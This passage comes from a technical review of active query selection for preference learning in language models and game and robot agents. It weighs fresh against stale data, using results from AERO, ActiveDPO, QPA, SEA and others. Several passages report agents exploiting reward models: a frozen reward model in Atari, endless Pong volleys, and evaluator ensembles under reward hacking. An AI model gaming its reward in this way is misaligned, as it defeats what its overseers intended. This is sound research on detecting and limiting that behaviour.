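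A rough formula makes the argument easier to examine. Suppose the usefulness of a label varies across the pool with standard deviation $s$, and the acquisition score has correlation $\rho$ with usefulness. If the developer labels the top fraction $f$ of the pool, the chosen pairs are on average more useful than random ones by about

$$\rho \cdot i(f) \cdot s,$$

where $i(f)$ measures how selective the choice is. For bell-shaped distributions it is about 1.2 for the top 30% and 2.5 for the top 50 pairs out of 3,000. (The formula ignores overlap between the chosen pairs, which matters when many are near-copies.) In these terms, Oh and colleagues propose that $s$ is small in a fresh pool. A stale pool would have a larger $s$, because it mixes relevant responses with many that the policy no longer writes.

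If $s$ were close to zero, however, APL and random selection would tie. With GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85.1% of comparisons after random selection and 66.4% after APL, with a standard deviation of only about one point in each arm. The choice of pairs to label evidently mattered a great deal, and APL chose worse pairs than random selection did. This suggests a negative $\rho$ or a loss of variety among the chosen pairs. A negative correlation is plausible, because a policy that is usually right when confident learns little from pairs with a wide margin.

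It could also explain why, with GPT-5-mini on harmlessness, APL kept benchmark accuracy slightly higher for all three models but won fewer comparisons. If its pairs produced smaller updates, the policy would stay closer to its starting point, so it would improve less but also lose less benchmark accuracy. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did for online and offline training, would test this.

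Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, no prompts from coding or long-form reasoning, and only one acquisition function. They name diversity-based methods as an obvious alternative. Their experiments are good evidence against the function they tested on fresh data, but they don't establish that query selection can't help when the pool is fresh.

### Buying labels only where an ensemble disagrees

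Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts deserve a real label. For every prompt in a batch of 128, the current policy writes 20 responses, and each of 20 small reward models votes for the one it scores highest. If response $j$ receives a share $p_j$ of the votes, the vote entropy of the prompt is

$$VE(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy of the votes is 0 when all 20 models vote for the same response. A split of 17 to 3 gives 0.42, which is close to the typical value that Singhal and colleagues observed. A split of 10, 5 and 5 gives 1.04, and only about a tenth of prompts exceeded that.

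AERO divides each batch into prompts with high and low vote entropy, setting the threshold automatically with a formula from image processing. For a high-entropy prompt, it chooses two responses by the same rule as Liu and colleagues and requests a label from the annotator, an 8-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. For a low-entropy prompt, it instead takes the pair about which the ensemble is most confident and uses the ensemble's prediction as a synthetic label. In both cases, it discards pairs for which the individual members' predictions are close to 50-50. The policy trains on both kinds of label, but the ensemble trains only on the annotator's, so that it isn't trained on its own errors.

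These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Iterations | Online DPO: labels bought | Score | AERO: labels bought | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 29.71 | – | 29.71 |
| 100 | 12,800 | 37.01 | 6,600 | 40.60 |
| 200 | 25,600 | 39.48 | 12,500 | 40.89 |
| 300 | 38,400 | 40.47 | 18,300 | 44.39 |

AERO finished 3.9 points ahead with less than half the labels. The comparison used a single run of each method, and at 200 iterations the lead was only 1.4 points.

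AERO trained on more preference data than its label counts suggest. In 300 iterations it drew 38,400 prompts, as online DPO did, and most of the roughly 20,000 it left unlabelled still supplied a synthetically labelled pair. At about 12,500 labels, AERO had therefore run twice as many iterations as online DPO. It also chose its pairs from 20 responses per prompt, whereas online DPO had only two. The gain over online DPO could come from the synthetic labels, the larger choice of responses or the routing of prompts. SEA, an earlier active method from Liu and colleagues that also uses synthetic labels, reached 44.36 with 27,300 labels, so most of the gain in score doesn't require AERO's routing.

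Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of AERO's routing on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a control that sends the same share of prompts to the annotator but picks them at random. The control generates responses, chooses pairs and makes synthetic labels exactly as AERO does. Over three seeds, AERO's average win rate was higher at every number of labels, and its advantage over the whole range held in all three paired runs. They report the results as curves and don't give a number for the gap. If the routing made no difference, AERO would still come out ahead in all three pairs one time in eight.

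This control removes the most important confound, since both arms have about the same number of synthetic labels. But it doesn't fully isolate the selection effect, because prompts that aren't routed for real labels still get synthetic ones, which are likely to be wrong when the ensemble disagrees. Random routing would therefore let more wrong labels into the training data. AERO's advantage may come partly from avoiding these labels and only partly from getting informative real ones. An arm that dropped the unrouted prompts would separate the two effects.

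Even the synthetic labels that AERO does use are often wrong. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of them against the annotator, only 76.4% agreed, although these came from prompts on which the ensemble was mostly united. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem of shared errors in two formulas. Suppose each of $J$ models makes an error with a shared part $c$ and an independent individual part $u$. Then

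$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Errors shared by all the models in an ensemble add to the variance of its average error but not to the disagreement between models. With 20 models, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, the average error has a variance of 1.005, but the disagreement is only 0.095. AERO's 20 reward models all build on one pretrained encoder, so they probably share many errors, and vote entropy can't direct labels to those. Afrin and Shihab also note that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that ensemble-based active learning for language reward models did no better than random selection, and that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error.

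A further experiment complicates AERO's claim to save labels. Singhal and colleagues replaced the automatic threshold with fixed shares, sending the most contested 15%, 25% or 65% of prompts to the annotator. At 15%, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 labels. At 65%, it reached 66.8% with 39,800. The automatic threshold gave about 64% with 27,000. These are single runs, but almost four times as many labels made hardly any difference. The number of labels may not have limited this policy's performance. If so, a method could save thousands of labels without being good at choosing prompts. Random routing at 15% would have been an informative comparison, but the published control used only AERO's average share, which was close to half.

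### Choosing pairs that would teach something new

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs by the change each would make to the policy's parameters. In every round, the latest policy writes three fresh responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs, and the annotator labels 50 of them. The random, APL and ActiveDPO arms all regenerate their responses, but the APO baseline keeps its original ones, so comparing ActiveDPO with APO mixes the effects of selection and fresh responses.

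Let $\varphi$ be the difference between the gradients of the implicit reward for the two responses. It is a direction in parameter space, the one along which a label on that pair would push the policy. A matrix $V$ adds up $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the pairs already chosen, and ActiveDPO picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1} \varphi}.$$

If a policy has two parameters and $V$ starts as the identity matrix, pairs with $\varphi = (1,0)$ and $\varphi = (0,1)$ both score 1. After the annotator labels one pair of the first kind, another like it scores 0.71, and after ten labels it scores 0.30. A pair of the second kind still scores 1. The rule therefore spreads labels over different kinds of comparison, even within one batch. Real gradients have far too many dimensions for this calculation, so Lin and colleagues compress them to 8,192 numbers. They also rescale each gradient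 to the same length, because shorter responses tend to have larger gradients and the rule would otherwise favour them.

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering. ActiveDPO generally produced policies whose responses received a higher average reward than those from the other methods, though the paper shows these results only as curves. On summaries with Llama-2-7B, all the methods ended with about the same reward. The authors say that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models and on noisier data. If so, developers of large models can expect less from selection. The evaluation was fairly narrow, because the reward model that supplied the labels also scored the finished policies, on 100 prompts per task.

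APL did well here on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues attribute the Llama-2 result to the policy's improvement, since its widest margins increasingly belong to pairs it already ranks correctly, as the DPO weights also suggest. They say APL started well on Llama-2 because the margin rule caught early mistakes. That can't explain the first batch, in which every margin is zero, so APL's early lead was probably due to chance or to its entropy step.

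### Looking for prompts on which the policy prefers the loser

The margin rule ignores which of the two responses turns out to be better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, give that a central place. They score a labelled pair by

$$\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x),$$

which is high when the policy is more likely to write the losing response than the winning one. Nobody can compute this before the label arrives, so they use it to predict which prompts will be worth labelling next. They sort the prompts into clusters, label pairs from some of them, and then favour clusters with a high average score, with a bonus for those they have rarely sampled. The policy writes responses only to the prompts they choose.

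In each of three iterations, one arm used 30% of the prompts chosen at random and another used 30% chosen by this method. A third used all of them. In each cell, the first number is the average over benchmarks with definite answers, such as mathematics and coding, and the second is the average score on open-ended tasks:

| Model | Random 30% | Selected 30% | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.25 / 57.21 | 42.79 / 61.88 | 42.43 / 61.95 |
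| Qwen3-4B | 49.44 / 69.20 | 52.60 / 73.00 | 52.90 / 72.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.89 / 69.21 | 45.57 / 72.93 | 45.79 / 73.72 |

The selected 30% did about as well as the full set, while a random 30% fell three or four points short. Selection added only about 3% to the total computation for Llama-3-8B, so APL's twentyfold increase in computation isn't typical of active methods. The gain on open-ended tasks also held up (61.8 against 57.1) when the responses were judged by Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5.1, none of which had labelled the training data.

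Zhang and colleagues included a baseline, SeRA, that keeps the pairs with the largest implicit-reward margins in favour of the winner. It beat random selection by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the benchmarks with definite answers. Unlike APL, SeRA selects pairs after labelling, but its result shows how little a policy gains from pairs it already ranks confidently and correctly.

Response length could explain some of the gains. The score uses the log-probability of a whole response, so it tends to be higher when the winner is longer, and training on such pairs could lengthen the policy's responses and raise the judges' ratings. Longer responses wouldn't obviously help with mathematics or coding, where the gains were nearly as large. The contribution of the clustering step is also uncertain. In the published comparison of ways to form the clusters, a version with an off-the-shelf text-embedding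 model scores the same as random selection on all three models, to two decimal places. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row of the table is probably a copy of the other.

### Why the results conflict

The freshness of the pool can't explain why these studies disagree, because they all sampled from the current policy. It might still explain why selection looks better on pools that didn't come from the current policy. On two existing datasets of human comparisons, Melo and colleagues' method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistently higher accuracy than other selection methods on Anthropic's comparisons, averaged over 50 runs. But both measured how well a reward model ranked held-out pairs, and Tang and colleagues found that accuracy at ranking old pairs is a poor predictor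 of the quality of a policy's own responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* does train policies, and its selection rules beat fixed heuristics when labels were scarce, but it chooses among responses from many other models. All these experiments differ from that of Oh and colleagues in the acquisition function as well as the pool, and most also differ in the measure. Testing Oh and colleagues' explanation would require comparing one acquisition function with random selection on both a fresh pool and a stale one.

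The label budget probably explains some of the conflict. Lin and colleagues collected 50 labels per round, so each choice mattered, and they chose from a pool 60 times as large. Oh and colleagues trained on about 10,000 examples. The best rule can also change as labels accumulate. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, a rule that ignores the labels already collected did well at first and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up with the new method. But AERO kept its advantage over random routing at budgets of more than 20,000 labels, so a large budget doesn't always remove the benefit.

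The choice of measure matters more. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, APL was ahead in all three comparisons scored by Beaver, five of nine scored by Skywork, two of nine scored by DeBERTa and none of the six scored by GPT-5. With Beaver alone, active selection would have looked like a small success. AERO's results also depend on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, adjusted for style, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 17.0 before training, 17.7 after online DPO and 17.2 after AERO, with overlapping margins of error. Because Arena-Hard shows no clear benefit from preference training at all here, it can't show whether selection helped.

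Most of the conflict most likely comes from the acquisition function. Selecting for wide margins did poorly in Oh and colleagues' experiments, in some of Lin and colleagues' runs, and, in SeRA's version, in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The rules that beat random selection instead selected for disagreement within an ensemble, unfamiliar gradient directions, or prompts on which the policy had the ranking wrong. Each of these criteria is arguably more likely than a wide margin to find labels that would change the policy.

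However, all of those successes come from the teams that invented the rules, and APL also succeeded when its inventors tested it. The inventors had an incentive to tune their own method carefully, whereas Oh and colleagues had no method of their own to promote. The gradient rule of Lin and colleagues would be a good one to retest independently in the set-up of Oh and colleagues, with a GPT-5 annotator and a different model as the final judge.

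## Game and simulated-robot experiments that vary both freshness and selection

The experiments so far changed either where the responses came from or how the developer chose queries. Researchers who train agents to play games and control simulated robots have varied both since 2017. In this work, a short clip of the agent's behaviour takes the place of a response. The environment has a true score that the agent never sees. Researchers can use that score to label clips automatically and to measure how well the agent has learned, so controlled runs take little human effort.

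### Removing one component at a time

Christiano and colleagues started with a system that had both fresh clips and active selection. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed from the agent's own behaviour during training and chose among them by ensemble variance, using three reward models. They then removed one component at a time. Three of these ablations matter here:

- "Random queries" picks pairs at random and changes nothing else, so it measures the selection effect on fresh clips.
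- "No ensemble" trains a single reward model. One model can't disagree with itself, so this arm also picks pairs at random, and comparing it with the first arm shows what averaging several models contributes.
- "No online queries" collects all the labels at the beginning, when the agent has learned almost nothing. It measures what the system loses without fresh clips.

The experiments on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo used 700 labels and five runs per condition. The Atari experiments used 5,500 labels and three runs per condition, except that the offline condition seems to have used 5,000 labels. A program supplied the labels by choosing whichever clip had the higher true score.

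Christiano and colleagues present the results as one set of learning curves per task, without figures for the gaps. They single out the poor performance of the offline arm, and they write of their selection rule that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Fresh clips therefore helped more reliably than active selection, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With three to five runs per arm, some of the variation between tasks is probably chance. The labels contained no errors, so the rule can't have failed by wasting queries on comparisons that an annotator would get wrong.

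The experiment doesn't estimate the interaction between freshness and selection, which would take two offline arms, one with random queries and one with selected queries. Christiano and colleagues ran only one offline arm, and they don't say how they chose its queries.

The offline arm's failure on Pong shows how stale data can go wrong. In Pong, a player wins a point when the opponent misses the ball. The offline agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that captured only part of the true reward. An untrained agent misses nearly every ball, so its clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model trained on them can learn that losing a point is bad, but it has few examples showing that winning one is good.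 Under such a reward model, an agent can get the highest reward by prolonging a volley forever without scoring.

Choosing better queries from the same clips would have done little to prevent this, because an acquisition function can only pick clips that are already in the pool. In the online arms, the annotator would see the endless volleys soon after they began and could prefer any clip in which the agent scored.

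Even the full system used some stale clips. On the robot tasks, a quarter of its comparisons came from the untrained agent, and it collected new labels at a rate that fell over time, reaching half its initial value after two million frames. On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, to give new comparisons enough weight. The system therefore kept its data fresh both by collecting new labels and by discarding old ones, and no ablation separates their effects.

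### Why a later Atari system chose its clips at random

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built on this system but dropped active selection, because they had found that choosing clips by the ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed down the reward model's updates. They trained agents on nine games, starting from recordings of human play, and updated the reward model after every 100,000 steps. For each update, they drew clips uniformly at random from the agent's behaviour since the last one.

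The researchers give no figures for this comparison, so it is weak evidence about the size of any effect. But it is more credible than most negative results in one respect, because three of them had also worked on the 2017 system and had no reason to want its selection rule to fail.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested freshness by freezing the reward model from the most successful run on each game and training a new agent against it from scratch. The frozen model had already learned from 6,800 labels, including labels on skilled play, whereas the reward model in an ordinary run starts with 500 labels and receives the rest gradually. If only the information in the labels mattered, the new agent should have learned more easily than an agent in an ordinary run.

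The agent trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better than ordinarily trained agents in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It found behaviour that the frozen model wrongly scored highly, so its predicted reward kept rising while its game score collapsed. In ordinary runs, the annotator could mark such behaviour down once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

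Both arms used the same number of labels and random selection. The frozen arm had the best reward model from several runs, but it had no labels on its own agent's behaviour. A dataset from one agent's whole training run can evidently be stale for another agent on the same task, since the second may discover a trick that the first never tried. But only three of the nine games showed the large drop.

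### Queries about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Many newer methods train the agent partly on its past experience, stored in a replay buffer. They usually draw queries from that buffer too, so an acquisition function can pick clips of behavior the agent no longer shows. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why elaborate selection rules often barely beat random queries.

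Suppose a robot is learning to walk. Early on it falls in many odd ways, and its reward models rank these falls differently. A label comparing two such falls would make the reward model more accurate overall. But if the robot already stays upright and needs to learn to lift its feet, the label doesn't help it learn that.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Suppose that the learned reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the situations that the current policy visits, and that the agent's estimate of long-run reward adds an error of at most $\alpha$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much future reward counts, they show that

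$$\text{average error in estimated value} \ \leq\ \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an average reward error of 0.02 can grow into a value error of 2. Errors in situations that the policy never visits don't appear in the bound. However, the bound concerns how accurately the agent values its current policy. To improve, the agent also has to judge actions it rarely takes, so labeling some of those actions could still help.

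Their remedy, policy-aligned selection, picks pairs at random from the most recent trajectories, usually the last 10 instead of the 100 in the standard query buffer. It needs only one reward model because it doesn't measure disagreement between models. In a small navigation task with eight labels in total, both disagreement selection and random selection from the larger buffer mostly queried movements outside the current policy's range. Policy-aligned selection queried recent movements, and the policy learned faster.

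The full method, QPA, also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter training examples. The baseline, PEBBLE, uses disagreement among three reward models. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
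| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 84 ± 15 | 100 |

QPA led in every row of the table, though some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs. Its queries account for only part of its lead over PEBBLE. Another method, SURF, keeps disagreement selection but adds training examples and synthetic labels. With 150 labels on the walking task, PEBBLE scored 571, SURF 830 and QPA 862, so SURF closed most of the gap between PEBBLE and QPA without changing how queries were selected.

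Hu and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with policy-aligned queries as the only modification. It learned considerably better on three locomotion tasks, a result they report as curves. The comparison changes both freshness and selection, from selected queries on older behaviour to random queries on newer behaviour, so it can't measure either effect separately. It does show that, on these tasks, fresher clips helped more than disagreement selection on the older ones.

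In a further test that comes closer to measuring freshness by itself, Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the entire replay buffer and the rest from recent trajectories, keeping the method otherwise the same. Performance declined. Extending the recent buffer from 10 trajectories to 50 also removed the benefit on one task. Shrinking it to five didn't always help, perhaps because pairs from so few trajectories are too alike. Language models showed a similar problem when both responses came from one policy.

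Misalignment explains less of selection's failure than Hu and colleagues suggest. They cite Ibarz and colleagues as an example of selection that failed to beat random queries, but the clips in that system came from the agent's latest behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also drew clips from an agent that learned only from its current behaviour, and Hu and colleagues say this type of method does not have the misalignment problem. Selection still gave poor results in both cases, so something else must have gone wrong, such as unreliable uncertainty estimates from only three reward models. Hu and colleagues do not report comparing disagreement with random selection within the recent trajectories, so their results don't show whether an acquisition function helps once its candidates are relevant.

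Later designs differ in how recent their candidates are. *UBP2* (2026) ranks pairs across the whole replay buffer to avoid missing informative comparisons. Its score combines uncertainty with the predicted quality of the behaviour, which might steer selection away from old failures. *DAPPER* (2025), a method for robot skills, compares the current policy with an earlier one, so half of each query is always fresh. Its selection rule chooses the other half, favouring earlier policies that are easy to tell apart from the current one.

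### Choosing queries when no new behaviour is available

Few studies test query selection on entirely stale data and then train a policy with the resulting reward model. In one, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) used public datasets of recorded behaviour. For each dataset, they chose clip pairs, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train a policy on the same recordings.

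They first had to find tasks on which the labels could matter. On many of the datasets, a policy trained with every reward set to zero did about as well as one trained on the true reward. This happened because their training algorithm, AWR, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to high reward. When every reward is zero, AWR weights all actions equally and so copies the data, which works well if the data are good. Five tasks met their requirement that policies trained on uninformative rewards do clearly worse than those trained on the true reward.

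The scores below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. Each score summarizes three runs. The interquartile mean gives less weight to the best and worst runs.

| Task | Mean: random / disagreement | Interquartile mean: random / disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 / 93.5 | 89.5 / 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 / 86.4 | 90.6 / 91.4 |
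| HalfCheetah, data from a random policy | 96.1 / 113.7 | 99.3 / 101.6 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 / 105.0 | 75.2 / 138.5 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 / 89.0 | – |

Disagreement selection had a higher mean than random queries on four of the five tasks. But its 15-point lead on the medium maze nearly disappears in the interquartile mean, so one bad run with random queries probably caused the gap.

Shin and colleagues varied the number of labels on the HalfCheetah task, in which a simulated two-legged cheetah should run forward. With 50 initial queries and 10 more per round, disagreement selection scored 41.6 and random selection 34.2. These appear to be raw returns. A random policy has a raw return of −285.8 and a policy trained on the true reward has 11.0, so the gap of 7.4 between the selection methods is about 2.5 points on the table's scale. The number of queries per round, an incidental setting,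 had a larger effect. Disagreement selection scored only 31.1 with 5 queries per round and 32.5 with 20.

The advantage was smaller with 25 or 100 initial queries. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 labels are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection. If that is right, selection helps most with an intermediate number of labels.

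The result also depended on the policy's training algorithm. With CQL, another offline algorithm, random queries beat disagreement selection on both mazes, by 87.0 to 54.8 and by 41.1 to 33.1.

The traffic task supports the argument of Hu and colleagues that a better reward model need not produce a better policy. After ten rounds, the reward model trained on selected queries ranked 88.1% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 84.1% for the one trained on random queries, but its policy scored 21 points lower. *OPRIDE* (2026) tries to avoid this problem on fixed data by considering only policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far. It queries the pairs on which those policies differ most in estimated value, which should reduce the number of labels used on behaviour that no good policy would produce.

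Selecting pairs by disagreement showed no benefit over random selection when people provided the labels. Six participants each labelled 100 random pairs for the medium maze, and Shin and colleagues then trained on 15 of each participant's pairs, chosen at random or by disagreement. Averaged over participants, random selection scored 119.8 and disagreement 117.3. When they chose 15 from all 600 pairs, random selection scored 122.5 and disagreement 122.6. They expect disagreement to help more with larger pools, but it only matched random selection in this pool, which was six times as large.

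*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a set of policies for several annotators with conflicting goals, such as speed and low effort, and learns a separate reward model for each. The policies keep practising in the environment and the annotators keep answering queries, but every query comes from a buffer of behaviour recorded before the main training began. On a cheetah task with five runs per arm, *LEMUR* compared uniform sampling with a rule that picked the most uncertain pairs from ten times as many candidates. The uncertainty rule was consistently ahead by a small margin. Clip length mattered more than the selection rule, and *LEMUR* kept uniform sampling as its default.

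LEMUR also complicates the case for freshness. On this task, its policies retained over 90% of the return of policies trained on the annotators' true rewards, even though no annotator judged their behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' offline arm, whose labels were collected at the start, did much worse. This is probably because LEMUR's buffer came from an agent trained to explore as many different situations as possible, so it had better coverage than an untrained agent's clips. LEMUR's 3,900 labels per annotator may also have helped. Broad coverage may partly replace freshness where exploration can reach most of the behaviour that matters, which is easier for a simulated cheetah than for a language model writing essays.

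### From games and robots to language models

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to language models. Most of the agents begin with random behaviour, so their first clips look nothing like skilled play. A language model's first responses are already fluent, which should make early data less harmful. Other differences make selection look better in these experiments than it would on text. The synthetic annotators make no mistakes, and even the human annotators of Ibarz and colleagues erred only 5% to 10% of the time, whereas people comparing texts often disagree. The reward models also start untrained and learn from a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so each well-chosen label adds more than it would on the already rich language-model samples that Oh and colleagues describe. Finally, each agent practises a single task, while a language model answers many kinds of prompt,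 so a game such as Pong has no equivalent of AERO's rule for choosing which prompts to label.

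## Language-model experiments that vary both freshness and selection

Three language-model studies come close to the ablations that Christiano and colleagues ran on games and robots. Each compares labels on stale responses, labels on randomly drawn fresh responses, and labels on fresh responses picked by an acquisition function. These comparisons let us estimate the effect of freshness and the effect of selection on fresh data. None of the studies trained a policy on queries selected from stale responses, so they can't show whether selection would have helped as much with stale data.

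The studies also differ in which model learns from stale data. In SEA, the method of Liu and colleagues, the offline arm trains the policy directly on old pairs with DPO. In the other two studies, the policy trains on its own responses in every arm, and only the reward model learns from stale ones. Stale data does less harm there if the reward model can still judge new responses reasonably well.

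### Spreading a few queries over the pool

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, studied how best to use a few thousand queries to a GPT model as the annotator. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the better answers in about 3,000 exchanges from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of human-written conversations. This policy generated four responses to each of 16,800 prompts from another dataset. GPT scored a small share of these 67,200 responses from 0 to 5, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Llama-2 to predict the scores. This evaluator then scored the remaining responses, and they trained the policy with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring response to each prompt, about 15,000 pairs. They ran a single round to keep the comparison simple.

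In the two fresh arms, GPT scored 1,700 of the policy's responses, chosen either at random or by coreset selection. In the stale arm, it scored the OpenAssistant answers instead.

Coreset selection tries to leave no candidate far from a labelled one. A language model turns each candidate into a list of numbers $f(x)$, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The rule then looks for the set $S$, of a given size, that solves

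$$\min_{S}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j) \rVert .$$

An exact solution would take too long for a large pool, so Chen and colleagues built the set greedily, at each step adding the candidate farthest from those already chosen. With this method, the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen one is at most twice the minimum possible.

Suppose five candidates lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the developer can label two. Starting from 0, the greedy rule adds 10, which leaves every candidate within 3 of a labelled one. A random pair would miss the candidate at 10 in 60% of cases, leaving it at least 7 from a labelled one. The rule doesn't use a reward model, so errors in one can't affect its choices. But it tends to pick outliers, whether or not they matter for the policy. Oh and colleagues named this kind of diversity-based rule as the obvious alternative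 to the one they tested.

The study includes two versions of the rule, one that compares only the prompts and one that compares prompts and responses together. In the published comparison with stale queries, the caption names the version that includes responses, but the figures match the main results for the prompt-only version. The table below therefore treats them as prompt-only results. Besides AlpacaEval 2, the team used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, with five worked examples in the prompt or with none. The scores are changes in points from the fine-tuned starting policy, with the standard deviation over nine runs in brackets:

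| Responses that GPT scored | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU, 5 examples | MMLU, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | +0.84 (0.5) | +0.02 (0.2) | +0.66 (0.2) |
| Fresh, random | +1.18 (0.57) | +1.00 (0.25) | +0.10 (0.81) |
| Fresh, coreset selection | +1.33 (0.56) | +1.26 (0.55) | +0.54 (0.53) |
| *Freshness effect* | +0.34 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| *Selection effect* | +0.15 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

The selection effects are all positive but small compared with the variation between runs. Even if the nine runs in each arm were independent, the effects would be only 0.6 to 1.4 standard errors from zero. Among the freshness effects, only the gain on MMLU with five examples clearly exceeds the noise.

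The nine runs consisted of three DPO runs from each of three starting policies. All the arms shared these starting policies, so comparing the arms within each one gives a sharper test. Chen and colleagues made this comparison and found that coreset selection helped on five-shot MMLU only if the starting policy was strong. With the weakest starting policy, it did about as well as random selection or worse.

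They also tested budgets of 400, 1,200 and 4,800 queries. Counting both versions of the rule at all four budgets, coreset selection beat random selection in seven of eight comparisons on five-shot MMLU, but in only three of eight on AlpacaEval 2. MMLU mostly measures knowledge, which preference training isn't meant to add. AlpacaEval 2 is the benchmark closest to the purpose of preference training, and there is no sign that selection helped on it. Selection also did not reliably lower the evaluator's error on held-out scores, so it is unclear how it would have produced the gains on MMLU.

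### Two hundred training examples against fifteen hundred

The freshness effects in that table come from training sets of very different sizes. Nearly all the OpenAssistant answers got high scores, and an evaluator trained mostly on high scores learns to give high scores. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues kept only 200 of these stale answers for training, with equal numbers at each score. The policy's own responses varied more in quality, so they could use about 1,500 of the 1,700 for training and the rest for validation. The prompts also differed, because the stale answers were responses to OpenAssistant's prompts.

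The 400-query budget leaves about 200 fresh examples for training, which allows a comparison at nearly equal size. With random selection, the changes were +0.61, −0.83 and +0.19, in the order of the table's columns. The stale arm did better on all three benchmarks, by 0.23, 0.85 and 0.47 points. Its balanced scores may explain part of this difference, because the fresh examples in that run were not balanced in this way.

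Results were very different on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When the policy had to answer without writing out its reasoning, 200 stale examples lowered its score by 5.71 points, while 200 fresh ones raised it by 1.27.

Equal training sets are the right comparison for testing whether a fresh example is worth more than a stale one, but a developer who pays by the query needs to compare total query costs. GPT scored all 3,000 stale answers to find 200 usable ones, so the fresh arm cost less and trained on more examples. The main advantage of fresh responses in this experiment may have been that enough of them were bad. If the developer already knew the scores of the stale answers, about 500 queries would have been enough, and most of that advantage would have disappeared.

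The evaluator contributed more to the gains than the choice of queries did. Training the policy directly on pairs built from the 1,700 scores improved it by less than 0.1 points. Training an evaluator on the same scores and using it to label the other responses produced gains of more than one point on both AlpacaEval 2 and five-shot MMLU.

### Thompson sampling with an ensemble

Liu and colleagues built SEA around Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing among options whose value is uncertain. It draws a hypothesis at random, favoring more plausible ones, and takes the option that would be best if that hypothesis were true. SEA uses an ensemble of 20 small reward models as the hypotheses. If 15 of them score response A highest and five score response B highest, SEA picks A about three-quarters of the time. Early in training, the models' scores differ, so the choices vary widely. As labels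 accumulate, the scores converge, and SEA settles on responses that all the models score highly.

This gives the first response in a query. The choice of the second depends on who will compare the two. When a chatbot asks its own users, both responses should be good, so SEA draws another reward model and picks the response that this model rates highest, a method called double Thompson sampling. Paid annotators can tolerate a bad response, so SEA instead picks the one for which the ensemble disagrees most about whether it would beat the first.

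The experiments used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, already trained to summarise Reddit posts. Each method could use up to 50,000 labels from the Skywork reward model, which also scored the results. Each method was run three times. For each prompt, SEA sampled 20 responses from the current policy and selected two.

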